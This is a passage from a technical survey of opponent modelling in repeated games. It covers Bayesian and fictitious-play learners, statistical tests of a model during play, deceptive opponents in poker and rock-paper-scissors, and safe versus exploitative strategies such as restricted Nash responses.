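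| Method | Winnings in dollars |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's estimator | 0.573 |
| Sampled Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| Max a posteriori response | 0.537 |
| Equilibrium strategy that does best against this opponent | 0.173 |

The new method overtook the others within the first hundred hands and ended close to the maximum. But with only ten samples, the inconsistent Bayesian best response earned 97% of the maximum. In this small game, a model can be permanently wrong and still lead to nearly the best play. The opponents also came from the prior that all the methods used, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the prior is badly wrong.

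### The same problem in other methods

In policy reconstruction, an opponent is usually outside the modelled set because the model omits a factor that the opponent's decisions depend on. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model that only counts the opponent's moves can represent any player who uses a fixed mixture of rock, paper and scissors. It cannot represent a player who copies the modeller's previous move, because it does not take that move into account.

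A classifier has to choose one of its labels, even when none fits the opponent. The earlier rule labels an opponent a copier if it repeats at least 12 of the modeller's last 20 moves, and rock-leaning otherwise. If an opponent plays the move that beats the modeller's last move 80% of the time, and each other move 10% of the time, it repeats only about two moves in 20, so the rule labels it rock-leaning. The modeller switches to its prepared reply, always playing paper, and the opponent responds with scissors 80% of the time. The modeller then loses 0.7 a round on average, when it could have broken even by continuing to mix its moves.

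Recursive reasoning can fail when the opponent reasons at a depth the modeller hasn't considered. Suppose the modeller considers only level 0, which favours rock, and level 1, which favours paper, each making its preferred move 80% of the time and each other move 10% of the time. The opponent is at level 2 and favours scissors to the same degree. Scissors is equally unlikely at levels 0 and 1, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between them. The opponent's occasional rocks and papers do change the odds, but they are equally common, so they favour neither level on average. At even odds, the modeller plays paper and loses 0.7 a round on average. It can't learn how the opponent plays, even though it isn't certain of either level. Recursive reasoning can also fail when the opponent doesn't choose the best move given its beliefs, in which case adding more levels may not help.

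### When a wrong model is good enough

Barrett, Stone and Kraus (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain*, found that planning with an imperfect model can still be worthwhile. They used the pursuit game on a grid whose opposite edges are joined, so the prey can't be trapped against a wall and all four predators are needed to capture it. The agent replaced one predator and could not communicate with the others.

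The experiments used four kinds of hand-coded teammate. One heads for the nearest free cell beside the prey and mostly ignores the other predators. Another uses a fixed rule to assign the cells beside the prey and relies on the others following the same rule. The other two make partly random choices. On a 5-by-5 grid, teams of a single kind took 7.4 to 12.9 steps on average to capture the prey.

One study tested its agent with teammates the agent had no model of, using predators written by students. It kept the 12 of 41 submissions whose teams could capture the prey within 15 steps on average. The best team averaged 4.05 steps, faster than any of the researchers' own teams.

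Barrett and colleagues report that, in some situations, an agent joining an unfamiliar team did better by planning with an imperfect model of its teammates than by copying their behaviour. This is probably because the planner doesn't need to predict each step. If it expects a teammate to approach the prey from the left, it can cover another side, even if it is wrong about the route. The comparison with imitation doesn't show how much a correct model would have helped.

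Albrecht and colleagues study mathematically when wrong types are harmless. They consider tasks that end when the game reaches a goal state. In their example, the opponent alternates between left and right, starting with left. The modeller's list contains one type that always plays right and another that repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each is wrong about half the time. If the task is to match the opponent's move once, the modeller still succeeds by the second round, because both types correctly predict that the opponent will play right in that round.

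Now suppose the only type on the list alternates in the opposite order, starting with right. The modeller always expects to match the opponent and never does. Albrecht and colleagues call a list critical if it can trap the modeller in a cycle like this, where the modeller keeps choosing actions it thinks will complete the task, but only other actions would.

They suggest avoiding such traps by including a type that learns during play. In the opening example, the designer could add a type that counts the opponent's replies separately for each of the modeller's moves, starting each count at 1. Suppose the copier responds to 20 papers with 16 papers, 2 rocks and 2 scissors. The learning type is now about 500 times as likely as the uniform player, so the modeller starts to predict paper and switches to scissors. The designer had to include the modeller's last move as a possible influence, but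 did not need to think of copying.

Albrecht and colleagues also give a condition under which wrong types have no effect on completing the task. They compare an ideal modeller that always knows the true types with one that plans using its list and beliefs. The condition, called probabilistic bisimulation, requires a way to group the game's states so that:

1. the starting state is equivalent to itself in the two processes;
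2. goal states are only grouped with other goal states;
3. from equivalent states, both processes have the same probability of moving to each group.

If such a grouping exists, the two modellers are equally likely to finish within any given number of steps. For example, suppose a robot thinks its teammate will reach a door through the left corridor, but the teammate uses the right one. If the corridors are equally long and the robot's best action is the same either way, the designer can group the corresponding positions together, and the mistake doesn't change the probability of finishing within a given number of steps.

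Efficient algorithms can check this condition, but they need the opponent's true behaviour as an input. A designer can therefore use them before a match to test whether a list would work against a particular unlisted opponent, but a modeller can't use them to identify its opponent. The result also covers only whether and when the task is completed, so it doesn't apply to a game like repeated rock-paper-scissors, where the aim is to collect payoffs.

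### Testing a model during play

A modeller can also test whether its model is plausible without comparing it to other models, using a statistical test that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy developed in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (2015). They illustrate the difficulty with five rounds in which the model's predictions keep changing. The last column of the table shows the probability the model gave the observed action, divided by the highest probability it gave any action in that round.

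| Round | Predicted probabilities of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Observed action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

The model gave every observed action some probability, so no single round rules it out. Counting the actions doesn't show whether the model is correct either, because it never predicted a fixed mixture. But the average ratio is 0.47, and the expected average under a correct model is 0.81. Five rounds are too few to draw a conclusion, but a gap that persisted for hundreds of rounds would be strong evidence against the model.

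The test makes this comparison automatically:

1. In each round, it records the opponent's action and also draws a simulated action from the model, given the same history.
2. It scores both sequences of actions. The average ratio in the table is one possible score. A second uses the differences between the predicted probabilities, and a third compares how often each action occurred with how often the model expected it. The test can combine several scores.
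3. It takes the difference between the real and simulated scores, averaged over the match so far.
4. It repeats the calculation with N more simulated sequences in place of the real one. This shows how large the difference tends to be when the model is correct.
5. It fits a curve to these N results and divides the curve's height at the real difference by its maximum height. If the result is below 0.01, it rejects the model.

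The fitted curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided early in a match. If the curve is symmetric, the test rejects a model only when the real difference is at least about three standard deviations from the centre. With a correct model, this happens by chance about 0.2% of the time in any one round, so the 0.01 threshold doesn't correspond to a 1% chance of rejecting a correct model.

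Whether the modeller can detect that its model is wrong depends on the scores it uses. In the opening example, the modeller believes that the copier is a uniform player. The first two scores can't detect the mistake, because a uniform model gives every action the same probability and therefore the same score. The third can, because the model gives paper a probability of one third and the copier plays it 80% of the time. But if the modeller mixed its moves evenly, the copier's moves would also look random, and none of the three scores would detect the mistake. Only a score that compared the copier's moves with the modeller's previous ones would detect the pattern.

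Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first tested the method on players whose action probabilities were drawn at random for each round. They ran 1,000 matches of 10,000 rounds, half with the correct model and half with a wrong one, and measured how often the test made the right decision. With most combinations of scores, accuracy was close to 100%, even with 20 possible actions. The third score alone was very poor at detecting wrong models, because over a long match all these players use every action about equally often. With only 10 simulated sequences, average accuracy was still 90%. Using 50 sequences raised accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, and increasing the number to 100 added almost nothing more. An update took less than 10 milliseconds.

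The next experiments used the 78 two-action games and three kinds of generated player from the study of prior beliefs, all of which react to what the other player does. The test usually accepted correct models, but its accuracy on wrong ones was mixed. The test uses only the moves actually played, so it can miss a wrong decision tree that differs from the true one only in branches the modeller's moves never reach. Accuracy improved significantly, especially for decision trees, when the modeller chose its moves at random and so explored more of these branches. It remained fairly low for neural networks, partly because two different networks can give almost identical probabilities.

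Some of these missed rejections would do little harm. If a wrong model correctly predicts everything that happens, the modeller loses nothing by using it to predict the next move. The danger is in planning, because the test can't detect a trigger player before the first defection.

### After a rejection

Albrecht and colleagues suggest that a modeller that keeps rejecting its types could try a different set or switch to a default plan, such as the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. It could also use policy reconstruction to fit a new model to the moves it has recorded. If the rejected model was the uniform player and the real opponent is the copier, the 20 recorded replies to paper are already enough to show what the opponent is likely to play after another paper.

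The modeller can apply the test to each type separately or to the weighted average of all of them. If the test rejects only one type, the modeller can drop that type and keep the rest. Rejecting the average is more serious, but early in a match it may only mean that the weights have not yet settled, so the modeller should wait to see whether the rejection persists. Even a persistent rejection doesn't show what is wrong with the model. The opponent may have been outside the list from the start or may have changed its strategy during the match.

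### Transfer to unfamiliar opponents

A model learned from some opponents may also work on others. Petran and Edelkamp (2027) tested this in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, using a game where two players compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each player can see up to two cells away in thick fog and five in thin fog. Their learner used a neural network to estimate the value of each move. A second network predicted where the opponent was heading and supplied this prediction as a map of probabilities.

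The learner trained against a forager that goes for the nearest food and gives up on it if the learner seems closer. The learner then faced two other opponents without further training. One was a forager that picks a food item at random and sticks with it. The other was a tracker that sees the whole grid and tries to reach the food nearest the learner first.

The table shows results from a map with seven scattered food items, in the setting where training was most stable. The third column shows how much more food the learner collected per game than a similar learner without an opponent model. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the predictions with zeros after training.

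| Opponent | Fog | Advantage | Advantage with predictions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training opponent | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Training opponent | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Other forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Other forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The learner kept most of its advantage against the other forager, though the thick-fog result varied widely between the three training runs. It lost almost all of its advantage against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp attribute the difference to the opponents' goals. A forager's movements reveal which food it is after, which the learner could not otherwise know, but a tracker's target depends on the learner's own position, which the learner already knows.

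The evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks in the table. Petran and Edelkamp trained the prediction network on games that included the second forager, so this opponent was new to the learner but not to the network. The tracker was the only opponent new to both. The network may have failed to help against the tracker because its training games didn't include one, and the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from theirs.

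The opponent model also made training more reliable, a benefit separate from predicting the opponent during a match. In a less stable training setting, learners sometimes failed to learn a good strategy without the model but never with it. In that setting, the learner with the model collected 0.52 more food items per game against the tracker in thick fog than the learner without it, and removing the predictions did not change this advantage.

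## Opponents that learn, change or deceive

An opponent that learns keeps changing its strategy, so evidence from its earlier moves goes out of date. If the opponent is also modelling the modeller, it can learn from every move the modeller makes to exploit it.

### Two players who count each other's moves

Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, each best-responding to the frequencies of the other's past moves. Both open with rock and break ties in favour of rock first and paper second. Wang (2025) shows in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* that they make the same move in every round, playing one rock, then three papers, five scissors, seven rocks and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, close to the even mixture of the equilibrium.

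Their predictions are much worse than these totals suggest. Both players chose scissors in each of the last 59 of the 900 rounds, yet during that run neither gave scissors a probability above 36%. Each player wrongly assumes that the other plays a fixed mixture.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) states the result for any starting beliefs and any way of breaking ties. If a game has many equilibria, however, the frequencies may never settle on one. In one of Moon's examples, a player has two actions, and any mixture that uses the first between 25% and 75% of the time is an equilibrium strategy. Without prior beliefs, the player's frequencies approach this range but keep drifting.

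Fictitious play can also converge very slowly. In rock-paper-scissors, the exploitability of each player's average mixture is 0.022 after 900 rounds and 0.0022 after 90,000, so it falls in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that fictitious play converges at this rate in all zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Pan, in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), found games where convergence is slower if ties are broken unhelpfully. Wang then built a game with ten actions per player and no ties after the first round, in which the error shrinks only as t^(−1/3).

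Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that there is no limit to how slowly fictitious play can converge. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions in which the error after t rounds shrinks as t^(−1/k), so halving the error takes 2ᵏ times as many rounds. That is 4 times as many in their smallest game, which has 4 actions, and 256 times as many in the game with 76 actions. Nobody yet knows which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate, or how slow convergence can be in a game of a given size.

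### Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum games, the frequencies may not converge. In *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964), Shapley gives an example in which two players each choose 1, 2 or 3. Player A scores 1 if the numbers match. Player B scores 1 if its number is one lower than A's, counting 3 as one lower than 1. Otherwise, each player scores 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and score an average of 1/3 a round.

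The table shows two fictitious players who both start with 1 and keep their current number in a tie.

| Rounds | A plays | B plays | Who scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A |
| 2–3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 4–7 | 3 | 3 | A |
| 8–14 | 3 | 2 | B |
| 15–26 | 2 | 2 | A |
| 27–45 | 2 | 1 | B |

After round 1, B expects another 1 and switches to 3. A keeps playing 1 until after round 3, when it has seen more 3s than 1s, and then also switches to 3. B moves to 2 once it has seen more 3s than 1s from A, and so on. Before each switch, the opponent's new moves have to outweigh a longer history than before. In round 46 both players are back at 1, and the cycle starts again with longer runs.

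Shapley calculated that the runs grow exponentially longer. Each run approaches 1.466 times the length of the one before, so a full cycle takes about ten times as long as the last, and the frequencies never converge. After 45 rounds, A has played 2 in 69% of rounds and 1 in only 7%.

Both players still do better than in equilibrium, scoring 17 (A) and 28 (B) in these 45 rounds, where equilibrium play would average 15 each. However, *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) gives an example in which both players permanently earn less than in equilibrium, though it conjectures that in most games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium they typically earn more on average.

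The cycle also depends on where the players start. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (Ganzfried, 2022) simulated a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 2, a loss 1 and a tie 0. With Shapley's starting moves, one player had played the three moves 31%, 60% and 9% of the time after 100,000 rounds, and 39%, 6% and 55% of the time after a million. But about a third of 100,000 runs from random starting mixtures converged to equilibrium.

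Even convergence doesn't mean that the players have learned to predict each other. For example, suppose two partners each choose left or right and score only if they match. One starts with imaginary counts of the other's past choices, 1 for left and 0.5 for right, and the other starts with the reverse. In the first round, one goes left and the other goes right. Each now expects the other to repeat that choice, so both switch and miss again. They keep switching in this way and never score, even though their frequencies approach one half, which is an equilibrium mixture.

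### When Bayesian players learn to predict each other

Players who use fictitious play fail here because they never consider that the other player might be reacting to them. A Bayesian player can consider any strategy, including strategies that learn. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two Bayesian players can both learn to predict each other's play accurately.

"Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium" (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies an infinitely repeated game in which both players update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule and best-respond to those beliefs. Its theorem requires absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability under the players' real strategies must also have positive probability under each player's starting beliefs. If this condition holds, the players' predictions of future play become arbitrarily accurate,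 and play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The reason is easiest to see when a player's list includes the opponent's true strategy. If that strategy has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the player's overall probability for any sequence of moves is at least a thousandth of the true probability. Each inaccurate prediction lowers the logarithm of the ratio between the two, on average, by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Since the ratio can't fall below 1/1,000, the expected divergences over the whole match add up to at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the errors must fade over an endless match. Predicting an even mixture for the rock-leaning player adds 0.059 nats a round, so a player could make that mistake for at most about 117 rounds.

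Once both players predict each other well, each plays nearly the best response to what the other will do, so their play is close to an equilibrium. Each can still be wrong about how the other would respond to moves that are never made, such as a defection against a trigger player. Albrecht and colleagues note that Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz later extended the theorem to interactive POMDPs.

Absolute continuity is a stricter condition than it sounds, and the two players using fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors violate it. Their runs of one, three, five and so on are certain to continue forever, but each player believes the other is playing a fixed mixture and so gives that endless pattern a probability of zero.

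Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, point out that the condition is harmless in a finite match, where it only ensures that Bayes' rule always applies. In an infinite match, it also covers events that nobody could observe in finite time. Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe the condition as agreement about what is possible. They give another proof of convergence but doubt that the result is very relevant, because it assumes so much agreement from the start.

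The condition isn't always necessary, though. A modeller who starts with a Dirichlet distribution gives zero probability to an opponent playing rock exactly one third of the time in the long run. A player who chooses uniformly at random is certain to do this, yet the modeller's predictions still converge to the truth.

### Why prediction and optimal play can conflict

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) shows that players cannot always get suitable beliefs by giving some probability to every reasonable strategy. In many infinitely repeated games, if both players hold sufficiently diverse beliefs and optimise against them, each chooses a strategy that the other was certain it would not use.

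A later version of the argument, by Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, published in 2005, shows that three conditions cannot all hold in a large class of games:

- **Learnability:** if the opponent uses any strategy the player considers possible, the player's predictions become accurate in all but a vanishing share of rounds.
- **Consistency:** each player has a best response among the strategies that the other considers possible.
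- **Diversity:** the players consider similar ranges of strategies, and neither range is too narrow.

The proof relies on what Nachbar calls an evil twin, an opposing strategy that would make a player regret its own strategy once it had learned to predict the twin's moves. If a player always copies the opponent's last move, its evil twin plays whatever beats the twin's own last move and wins every round after the first. Even the uniform player has an evil twin, "always rock". This doesn't beat the uniform player, but anyone who had learned to predict the rocks would play paper and earn 1 a round instead of an average of 0.

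Diverse beliefs include these twins, so if player 2 thinks that player 1 might be a copier, player 1 thinks that player 2 might be the copier's evil twin. By learnability, player 1 would eventually recognise the twin and want to stop copying. Copying forever is therefore not optimal, because switching strategy after recognising the twin does better. The same argument shows that no strategy player 2 considered possible is optimal for player 1, so player 1's best response must be one that player 2 had excluded.

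In fictitious play, for example, beliefs are learnable, because a player who actually used a fixed mixture would become predictable, and they are diverse, because they include every mixture. But they aren't consistent, because the best response to them is not a fixed mixture. Nachbar compares this to each player being certain that they are the more sophisticated one. The 1997 paper left open whether players could avoid this problem by randomising and only roughly optimising, and the later paper shows that they can't.

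Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, reached a similar conclusion by assuming that players are unsure of each other's payoffs. In some very simple games of this kind, rational players almost never learn to predict each other even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium.

Hide-and-seek with two places illustrates why. Suppose each player also gets a small bonus, unknown to the other, for choosing one of the places. A player who cares only about the current round will randomise only if its prediction makes both places exactly equally attractive, which is very unlikely with arbitrary bonuses. Otherwise both players make a definite choice, and in every such round at least one of them has misjudged what the other was certain to do. It is the hider if the choices match and the seeker if they differ.

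### How far the impossibility results reach

In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that Nachbar asks for too much. To reach equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not everything the opponent might conceivably do. Under this weaker requirement, consistent beliefs exist in many of the games that Nachbar's result covers, including coordination games. The reply is intuitive for the two partners choosing left or right, because an evil twin there would keep avoiding its partner and so never score, and a player has little need to prepare for such a partner. In rock-paper-scissors, the copier's evil twin wins every round, so that opponent is much harder to dismiss.

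Another answer is to drop the requirement that both players predict correctly. Albrecht and colleagues observe that game theorists mostly ask whether learning leads to equilibrium, while an AI designer controls one agent and wants it to do well. One player can predict correctly when its opponent uses fictitious play, because the opponent chooses its moves from counts of the modeller's own past moves. A modeller that knows the rule, including how it breaks ties, can calculate the next move and beat it every time. The impossibility results become a problem for this modeller only when its opponent starts predicting it in the same way.

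### Opponents that switch strategy

An opponent may also change for reasons unrelated to the modeller. The simplest defence is to give older observations less weight, as Vexbot does in poker. Discounting them more heavily lets the model respond to changes sooner but makes its estimates noisier.

This example returns to the rock-leaning player who switches to favouring paper, this time after a long spell. The table gives a normal approximation of how often a modeller picks the wrong reply before the switch. It also shows how long the modeller's average estimate then takes to favour scissors, the new best reply.

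| Factor per round | Equivalent number of observations | Wrong reply before the switch | Rounds to find the new reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 | about 1 in 3 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 39 | about 1 in 8 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 199 | about 1 in 300 | 110 |

With undiscounted counts, the delay is twice as long as all the play before the switch, so a 1,000-round spell of favouring rock would take 2,000 rounds to overcome. No discount factor is best in general. Shorter memories suit opponents who switch more often and have stronger habits.

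Forgetting can also help two learners coordinate. *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* (Foster and Young, 1996) shows that players who eventually forget old moves and occasionally act at random coordinate in the long run with probability one, in games where ordinary fictitious play fails. In the example of the two partners who keep missing each other, they match once one of them randomly repeats a move while the other switches, and from then on both expect to match again.

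Change detection avoids some of the trade-off by keeping a long memory until there is evidence of a switch. A standard method is the cumulative-sum test, which adds up the log odds in favour of the new strategy and never lets the total fall below zero. For a switch from favouring rock to favouring paper, this amounts to adding 1 for every paper, subtracting 1 for every rock and ignoring scissors. When the total reaches a threshold, the modeller discards its old counts.

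| Threshold | Average delay after a switch | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 rounds | 104 rounds |
| 6 | 20 rounds | 480 rounds |
| 8 | 28 rounds | 2,008 rounds |

These delays apply if the total is at zero when the opponent switches. Raising the threshold from 4 to 8 a little more than doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 19 times rarer, a much better trade-off than decaying weights give. However, the modeller has to know what kind of change to look for. If the opponent switches to favouring scissors, the rocks and papers balance out. A test with a threshold of 6 then takes 84 rounds on average to raise an alarm, and the alarm indicates the wrong new strategy.

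A switch is easier to detect when the opponent's habits are more consistent. ELPH, for example, adapted well to switches between two nearly deterministic rules, as long as each rule lasted more than about 15 symbols. An opponent who only tends to favour one move can switch every 15 rounds, which is too often for any of the methods in the tables to adapt.

### Opponents that play to be misread

A deceiver chooses its early moves to produce a false model, then exploits the modeller's response. Sometimes the early moves sacrifice no expected payoff. The rock-paper-scissors classifier from the earlier example mixes evenly for 20 rounds, then labels the opponent a copier or a rock-leaning player. Every move earns zero on average during those rounds, so the opponent is free to avoid copying. The classifier then labels it rock-leaning and plays paper for the rest of the match. In a 1,000-round match,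 the opponent can win all of the last 980 rounds by playing scissors.

Tournament programs have to expect this sort of thing. Darse Billings, later one of Vexbot's authors, ran the first international competition for rock-paper-scissors programs in 1999, with matches of 1,000 rounds. The winner, Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder, doesn't trust any prediction at face value. If a predictor indicates that the opponent will play rock, the program considers three replies:

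1. Paper, which beats rock.
2. Rock, in case the opponent expects paper and plays scissors.
3. Scissors, in case the opponent expects rock and plays paper.

The program also runs the predictor on its own moves, to estimate what the opponent might expect, and gets three more candidates in the same way. It keeps a running score of how each candidate rule would have done so far and plays the one with the highest score. It is therefore reasoning recursively, with past results determining the depth. One of its options is to play at random, which limits its losses against a program that can predict all its other rules. To deceive it, an opponent has to lose points by letting one of the rules win for a while before beating it.

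In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024), Alon, Barnby and colleagues studied deception between simulated players who reason to different depths. In their main game, a sender gets 1 unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round.

The shallow receiver considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start low and raise their offers after refusals, but one wants to keep at least 10% for itself and the other at least 50%. Refusing early offers helps against these two but not against a random sender, whose next offer doesn't depend on the receiver's answer.

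The deeper sender simulates this reasoning and poses as random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which the two bargaining types would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver stays convinced that the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make each of the 11 possible offers, so a string of low offers is as likely as any other string. On average, the deeper sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected it to.

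The receiver can't represent a sender that is modelling it, but it can notice that something doesn't fit. Alon and colleagues give it two checks, which resemble the tests of a fixed model described earlier:

- **Typical behaviour:** the receiver simulates many offer sequences from each type and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress unusually well, so a sender who keeps making the same low offer stands out from a random one.
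- **Expected reward:** the receiver compares its total winnings with the totals it would expect from each type.

If a type fails either check, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the match. Once no types are left, the receiver refuses every offer. This hurts both players, but the deeper sender can foresee it and so has a reason to avoid it. In the simulations, the sender still posed as random but had to vary its offers and make some higher ones. With one choice of settings, the ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

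A smaller gap doesn't always mean the receiver is better off. Against the sender that wants to keep only 10%, some settings left the receiver's reward almost unchanged and others cut it by more than half, because the alarm ended the bargaining. Strict settings also raised false alarms against senders that really were random, so the receiver turned down money for no reason. No setting was best against all three senders. The deceiver in these tests knew exactly how the alarm worked. That made the tests hard for the checks, but it also made the threat more effective than it might be against an opponent that didn't know about the alarm.

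Alon and colleagues also tested a zero-sum game that uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random and kept for the whole match. The row player may know which table applies, but the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. Neither player sees any payoffs until the end. These are the row player's scores, and the column player's scores are the negatives of these.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
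|---|---|---|---|
| **Table 1, top** | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| **Table 1, bottom** | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| **Table 2, top** | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| **Table 2, bottom** | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose table 1 applies and the row player knows it. A shallow row player expects the three columns equally often, so it plays top, which averages 2, rather than bottom, which averages 0.67. The column player infers that table 1 applies and plays middle, so the row player gets 0. A deeper row player starts with bottom, as if table 2 applied. The column player is deceived and plays left, and the row player gets 4. But a column player who reasons one level deeper still recognises the bluff and plays right, so the row player loses 2 each time it plays bottom again.

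Without the checks, this row player attributes the unexpected moves to chance and keeps losing. If it runs them, it notices that the column player's moves are not typical of any opponent it can model, and switches to the row whose lowest score is highest. In table 1 that is top, which never scores below 0. The column player's best reply is middle, and both players score 0.

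## Whether to act on the model or play safe

The row player in that last game stops using its model and picks the row with the best guaranteed score. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can do much the same from the first round without modelling its opponent.

A modeller can play safe by using an equilibrium strategy. In equilibrium, the opponent can't gain by changing its strategy alone, and in a two-player zero-sum game the modeller loses only what the opponent gains. So no opponent can push the modeller's average score below the value of the game, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. The modeller needs no observations, no list of types and no guess about how deeply the opponent reasons, and a deceptive opponent can't mislead it. Li and Huang (2026) note in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* that this guarantee underlies the superhuman poker programs of the last decade.

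Equilibrium play can also win. It only breaks even in rock-paper-scissors, but in poker many mistakes lose money even against a player who isn't trying to exploit them. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested CFR5, a near-equilibrium program for two-player limit Texas hold'em, against seven other programs, and it beat them all.

But safe play often wins much less than it could. One of the seven, A60, loses 2.17 small bets a hand to a strategy built to exploit it, but lost only 0.093 to CFR5. In *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, McCracken and Bowling (2004) ran tournaments with 25 programs from the first international rock-paper-scissors competition, and the one that chose its moves at random came 20th.

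### Where the guarantee fails

In a three-player game, two players can change strategy together. Suppose each player chooses heads or tails, and a player who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. If all three toss fair coins, they are in equilibrium and each averages zero. But if two players secretly agree to always match each other, the third is the odd one out half the time and loses an average of 1 point a round while still playing the equilibrium strategy.

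When players share interests, a change of strategy can hurt both. If two partners score only when both choose left or both choose right, "always left" is an equilibrium strategy, but it earns nothing if the partner has settled on "always right". *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) makes this criticism of equilibrium play more generally. Ganzfried also finds maximising the worst-case payoff too cautious, because it assumes that the others will hurt the modeller even at their own expense. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, propose a compromise for such games. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction against a limit on how much it may risk.

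In large two-player games, the guarantee is only approximate because nobody can compute an exact equilibrium. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* that the usual standard of safety is too strict, since even a program that never tries to exploit its opponent may be exploitable.

### What a deviation buys

Suppose a modeller thinks it faces the rock-leaning player, so it plays paper with probability q and mixes evenly otherwise. If it is right, it gains an average of 0.25q a round. If the opponent actually plays scissors every time, it loses an average of q a round. If these are the only two possibilities, favouring paper gains on average only when the modeller is more than 80% sure of its model. This threshold is the same for any q, but a smaller q reduces the possible loss.

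The modeller can get a higher payoff against its model than the simple mixture gives, at the same risk. McCracken and Bowling call a strategy ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. Among all ε-safe strategies, the modeller can choose the one that does best against its model. The table compares the two approaches.

| Exploitability | Gain from the simple mixture | Gain from the best ε-safe strategy |
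|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.33 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With an exploitability of 1/3, the best strategy plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, and never plays scissors. The simple mixture still plays scissors, the worst move against this opponent, in 22% of rounds. The best strategy replaces those scissors with paper and rock, including enough rock to limit its losses if the opponent switches to scissors.

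Even with a correct model, the modeller may do better to wait. Nashed and Zilberstein point out that exploiting a weakness can reveal that the modeller has found it. Suppose the rock-leaning player would notice after 20 rounds of paper and switch to an even mixture. The modeller can gain about 5 points in total. If the stakes are ten times higher in the last 20 rounds, the modeller should wait until those rounds to exploit the weakness and gain about 50 points.

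### Best responses against the wrong opponent

Johanson and colleagues measured how much a poker player can lose by acting on a wrong model. For each of the seven programs, they usually recorded 5 million hands, built a model from the action counts and computed a best response to it. They then played each response against all seven programs and CFR5.

The responses did very well against their targets and badly against most other programs. The best response to A60 lost between 0.305 and 0.701 small bets a hand to each of the other programs, while a player who always folds loses 0.75. A60 is a weak program, yet it beat all six responses built for other targets.

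Small differences between the programs mattered too. Two of them, S1239 and S1399, came from the same algorithm and differed only in how long it had run. Against S1239, the best response to S1399 won about 30% less than the best response to S1239 did.

### The restricted Nash response

Suppose a modeller has studied an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands the same way. It wants to exploit those hands without being vulnerable in the rest. Johanson and colleagues turn this into a modified game:

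1. Before each hand, chance decides whether the opponent has to follow the model. This happens with probability p.
2. If the opponent doesn't have to follow the model, it plays freely and tries to win as much as possible.
3. The modeller doesn't know which case applies, so it needs one strategy for both.

The modeller's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. With p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

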